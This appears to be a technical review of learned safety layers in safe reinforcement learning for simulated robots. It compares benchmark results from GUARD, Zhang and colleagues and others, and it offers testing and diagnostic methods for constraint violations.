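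*GUARD* attributes the layer's poor results on the ant to the robot's strongly nonlinear dynamics. A survey by Zhao and colleagues, several of whom also built *GUARD*, similarly argues that the layer's linear assumptions don't hold for most real systems. But the benchmark can't separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of poor data coverage. The layer learned its model during the first third of training, a warm-up phase in which an unconstrained TRPO agent pursued the reward. Such an agent tends to repeat similar actions in similar states as it improves, so the data may not show what each of the ant's eight torques does on its own.

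In a simulator, an engineer could reset the ant to the same state many times, try a different random action each time, and fit a linear model to the results. If even this model has large errors, the action's effect is nonlinear. If it fits well but its coefficients differ from the network's, the network had poor data or poor training.

The cost and its limit may also have contributed. A robot incurs a cost only by entering a hazardous zone, and *GUARD* sets the limit to zero, with no margin. Under its published formula, the layer must then correct every action predicted to increase the cost, however slightly. For example, suppose the robot is far from any hazard, the sensitivity vector is (0.001, 0) because of a slight fitting error, and the policy proposes (0.8, 0.5). The predicted cost is only 0.0008, all of it due to the fitting error, but the layer changes the action to (0, 0.5).

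Such corrections could ruin an ant's gait and leave it stuck in a hazard. They would do less harm to the drone, because an action of zero makes it hover. They would also explain why the drone and the arm lost so much reward.

The warm-up itself incurred a high cost. Averaged over all of training, the three-joint arm's cost per step in the task above was 0.0115 with the layer and 0.0057 with the Lagrangian method, although the layer was safer at the end. Unconstrained TRPO averaged 0.0293, so a warm-up at that rate would account for 0.0098 of the layer's 0.0115.

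### Two rankings in one benchmark

*GUARD* groups the safety layer with the unrolling safety layer, a related method that repeatedly adjusts the action, and ranks the pair inconsistently. Its overview reports that the two methods reduce cost better than the Lagrangian methods and those based on CPO, but a later comparison of the three groups ranks them last for safety.

The published results support the later ranking of the safety layer against the Lagrangian method. Of the 45 tasks, the safety layer ended with a higher cost than the Lagrangian method in 37, and the unrolling layer in 42. Of the eight tasks where the safety layer had a lower cost, five used the drone and two used the three-joint arm. The safety layer was about even with CPO, with a higher cost in 23 tasks and a lower cost in 22, while the unrolling layer had a higher cost than CPO in 31.

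These counts include some small differences, and *GUARD* ran only two seeds per task, so individual wins mean little. The later ranking relies on averages over four test suites with low- and high-dimensional robots. One very bad result can dominate such an average, much as two tasks did when Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with a safety critic. It is more useful to ask which robots the layer worked for than where it ranks on average.

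### The unrolling safety layer

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the unrolling layer and compared it with the 2018 layer on six tasks, using TD3 and five seeds. A network called a cost critic estimates the discounted total of future violations, so the method accounts for violations beyond the next step. The policy learns to maximise reward minus five times the amount by which this estimate exceeds a limit of 0.1. If the estimate for the policy's action is still above the limit, the method moves the action in up to 20 small steps in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest. Each step changes a component of the action by at most 0.05, so 20 steps can reduce a component from 1 to 0.

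The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation after training on five of the tasks.

| Task | TD3, unprotected | 2018 layer | Unrolling layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor on a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The 2018 layer barely helped on the sixth task, navigation among hazards, where its figure was 5.2%, compared with 5.4% for unprotected TD3. The quadrotor figures warrant some caution because the paper's ablation study gives 24.2% instead of 48.4% for the same unprotected agent.

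Over the whole of training, the layer's benefit varied widely between tasks. It cut the share of steps with a violation from 62.6% to 8.0% for the ant, from 12.8% to 5.8% in navigation and from 6.2% to 4.0% in driving. It made little difference on the other three tasks. The pole task had violations on 18.3% of steps with the layer and 20.0% without it, and the arm's rate was slightly higher with the layer. These figures are for a version that did not use logged data, so it learned its model alongside the policy and stayed inactive for the first fifth of training.

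Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2018 layer's results to errors in its linear approximation and to its looking only one step ahead. Their ablation study suggests that policy training also contributed to the difference between the methods, and that it accounted for most of the unrolling method's advantage on the ant task. On that task, the method's specially trained policy violated constraints on 5.1% of steps without the corrections, while the corrections without that policy left violations on 38.9%, three times the 2018 layer's rate.

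This may also explain why the unrolling layer did so poorly in *GUARD*, which describes only the correction stage and lists no penalty weight for the policy. The 2018 layer cut the share of steps on which an ant broke the speed limit from 95% to 13%, so a complex body alone doesn't make the linear model useless. Torques affect speed more directly than they affect position, and an ant that often crosses the speed limit produces many records in which the cost changes.

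### Why the results differ

| | Dalal and colleagues | *GUARD* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety signal | Distance to each boundary | Cost inside a hazardous zone | 1 during a violation, otherwise 0 |
| Data for the model | Random actions, before training | Warm-up with an unconstrained agent | Collected during training |
| Limit | 0.05 or 0.1 inside the boundary | Cost of 0 | Cost of 0.1 |
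| Runs per task | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The benchmarks changed the robot, the signal, the data and the margin at once. Zhang and colleagues chose a binary cost because distances and similar signals require knowledge of each task. That is a fair way to compare general-purpose algorithms, but the 2018 method depends on a continuous signal. The benchmarks therefore show that the layer performs poorly when used off the shelf. It remains untested on an ant with a suitable signal, varied logs and a margin.

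### Recent comparisons and tests on real machines

Recent benchmarks give little new evidence about the 2018 layer. In Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX benchmark, a Lagrangian version of PPO was the only baseline to meet every cost limit at the two harder levels. But the benchmark limits cost to 25 per episode, so its results provide little evidence about a constraint that must hold at every step.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared two ways of deciding when to override a policy in Safety Gymnasium. A filter that used a learned estimate of safety reduced violations during training, while one that first simulated whether the robot could still stop had no violations. The second filter needs a simulator and a known safe state, but its result suggests that checking whether the robot can stop is more reliable than using a learned estimate.

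Cesareo and colleagues show that the number of safety violations can depend heavily on the starting conditions. Their exact quadrotor layer had no roll violations on its training path, but when the drone started far from the path, 3,069 episodes had one. A simpler layer that enforced only the tilt limits had 1,122. The violation rates are uncertain because the caption of the results gives 200 episodes, while the counts go up to 4,096, the number of parallel environments in training. They also report that the policy retains safer behaviour without the layer, but for that test they give only tracking errors and rewards, not violation counts.

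Several related methods have run on real robots. OptLayer trained a real arm with hand-written constraints. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) tested a physical air-hockey robot with and without an ATACOM layer. *CBF-RL* trained a humanoid with a safety filter and then had it climb stairs without the filter. Mestres and colleagues list the lack of hardware validation as a gap in safe reinforcement learning research. They ran their own tests on a humanoid and a drone, but used constrained training instead of a safety layer. None of these tests used a linear constraint model learned from logs, so the evidence for the 2018 method still comes from simulation.

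### Measuring errors where the layer acts

An engineer testing a safety layer should record the state, the proposed action, the executed action, and the predicted and measured values of the next signal at every step. The prediction must be for the executed action. The engineer also needs to keep a separate count of the steps on which the layer corrected the action.

A margin meant to cover the model's error on 99% of steps can meet that target overall and still fail often when the layer corrects an action, which is when the margin is needed. Suppose the error exceeds the margin on 500 of 100,000 test steps, or 0.5%. If the layer corrected only 2,000 actions and 400 of the 500 large errors occurred on those steps, the margin failed on 20% of the corrected steps.

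### Counting violations in every phase

The engineer should count violations separately for data collection, warm-up, training with exploration noise, evaluation and later operation. Each count should come with the largest amount by which the signal exceeded its limit and the number of episodes, which a reader needs to apply the rule of three. The engineer should also report entries into the margin, because they are more common than violations and reveal problems earlier.

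On a real machine, the engineer can set a practice limit well inside the true one and count how often the machine crosses it. These crossings do no damage, so the test can continue until there are enough crossings to estimate a rate. The test will miss any change in the physics close to the true limit, such as a relief valve that opens there.

### Correction and infeasibility rates

The share of actions that the layer corrects shows how hard the test was. If the policy rarely proposes anything dangerous, a lack of violations is weak evidence that the layer works. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* reports the fraction of proposed accelerations that were unsafe before filtering, and uses the same starting states to test policies saved at successive stages of training.

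A harder test replaces the policy with one that always proposes the most dangerous action, which for the cart on its track is full acceleration at every step. A layer that uses position as its signal fails within a few steps, although it might pass thousands of episodes with a policy that has learned to drive slowly.

The infeasibility rate is the share of steps on which no allowed action meets every predicted limit. The engineer should report it together with the use of slack and of the backup controller, since either can hide an infeasible problem. A rate of zero does not show that the real limits were met, because the layer computes feasibility from its own model. Cesareo and colleagues' solver always found a solution, even in the test where the drone rolled to almost 100 degrees.

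### Stress tests with changed dynamics

A safety layer may work only while the machine behaves as it did in the logs. Stress tests change one property at a time, such as the mass, friction, sensor noise, actuator delay or starting state, and increase the change until the layer fails. The level at which it fails is more useful than a single pass-or-fail result.

Suppose the cart's brakes lose 20% of their strength. The safety layer keeps the braking-distance signal x + v²/2 at or below 0.995, which leaves a margin of 0.005 for curvature. At x = 0.815 and a speed of 0.6, the signal is exactly 0.995, so the layer brakes fully. The weakened brakes need a distance of 0.225 instead of 0.18, so the cart stops at about 1.04, past the end of the track. To cover this fault, the layer needs an extra margin of 0.045 at that speed and 0.125 at the top speed of 1.

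Each test condition needs its own sample. To show with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than 1% of episodes, the engineer needs about 300 violation-free episodes with weak brakes and another 300 with a delayed sensor. The tests should also cover several layers fitted to separately collected logs, since a single fitted model may perform well by chance.

### From symptom to cause

Different faults can produce the same symptom. For example, the signal may rise after a correction because the model has the wrong sign or because the drift was stronger than the correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* adds that a mismatch between a model and the robot can make the direction of corrections inconsistent. The tests below change one thing at a time to find the cause. Tests that repeat a state exactly need a simulator.

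| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that tells the causes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors on held-out logs, large errors at corrected actions | Coverage or linearity | Collect varied actions near the limit and refit. The errors shrink if coverage was the cause and remain if the effect is nonlinear. |
| Errors that grow with the size of the correction, even after refitting | Linearity | Try many actions from one state and fit a linear model to the results. Large errors around it confirm the cause. |
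| A similar error at every action, including zero | Drift | Apply a zero action and measure the change in the signal. Then add a drift term and check that the error disappears. |
| A signal that rises after a correction | Coverage or drift | Raise and lower one action component from the same state. If the slope agrees with the model, drift outweighed the correction. If its sign is opposite, refit with a drift term, and suspect coverage if the sign stays wrong. |
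| Frequent violations no larger than the usual prediction error | Margin too small | Increase the margin by the largest usual underestimate. The violations should stop. |
| Accurate predictions, but several steps of slack or full correction before a violation | Infeasibility | Compute the lowest achievable prediction at each of those steps. If it was above the limit, the layer acted too late and needs a better signal or a longer horizon. |
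| Frequent slack in states from which the backup controller stays safe | Margin too large, or model error | Compare the predicted and measured signals for the backup's action. If they agree, reduce the margin. If the prediction is too high, check coverage, linearity and drift. |
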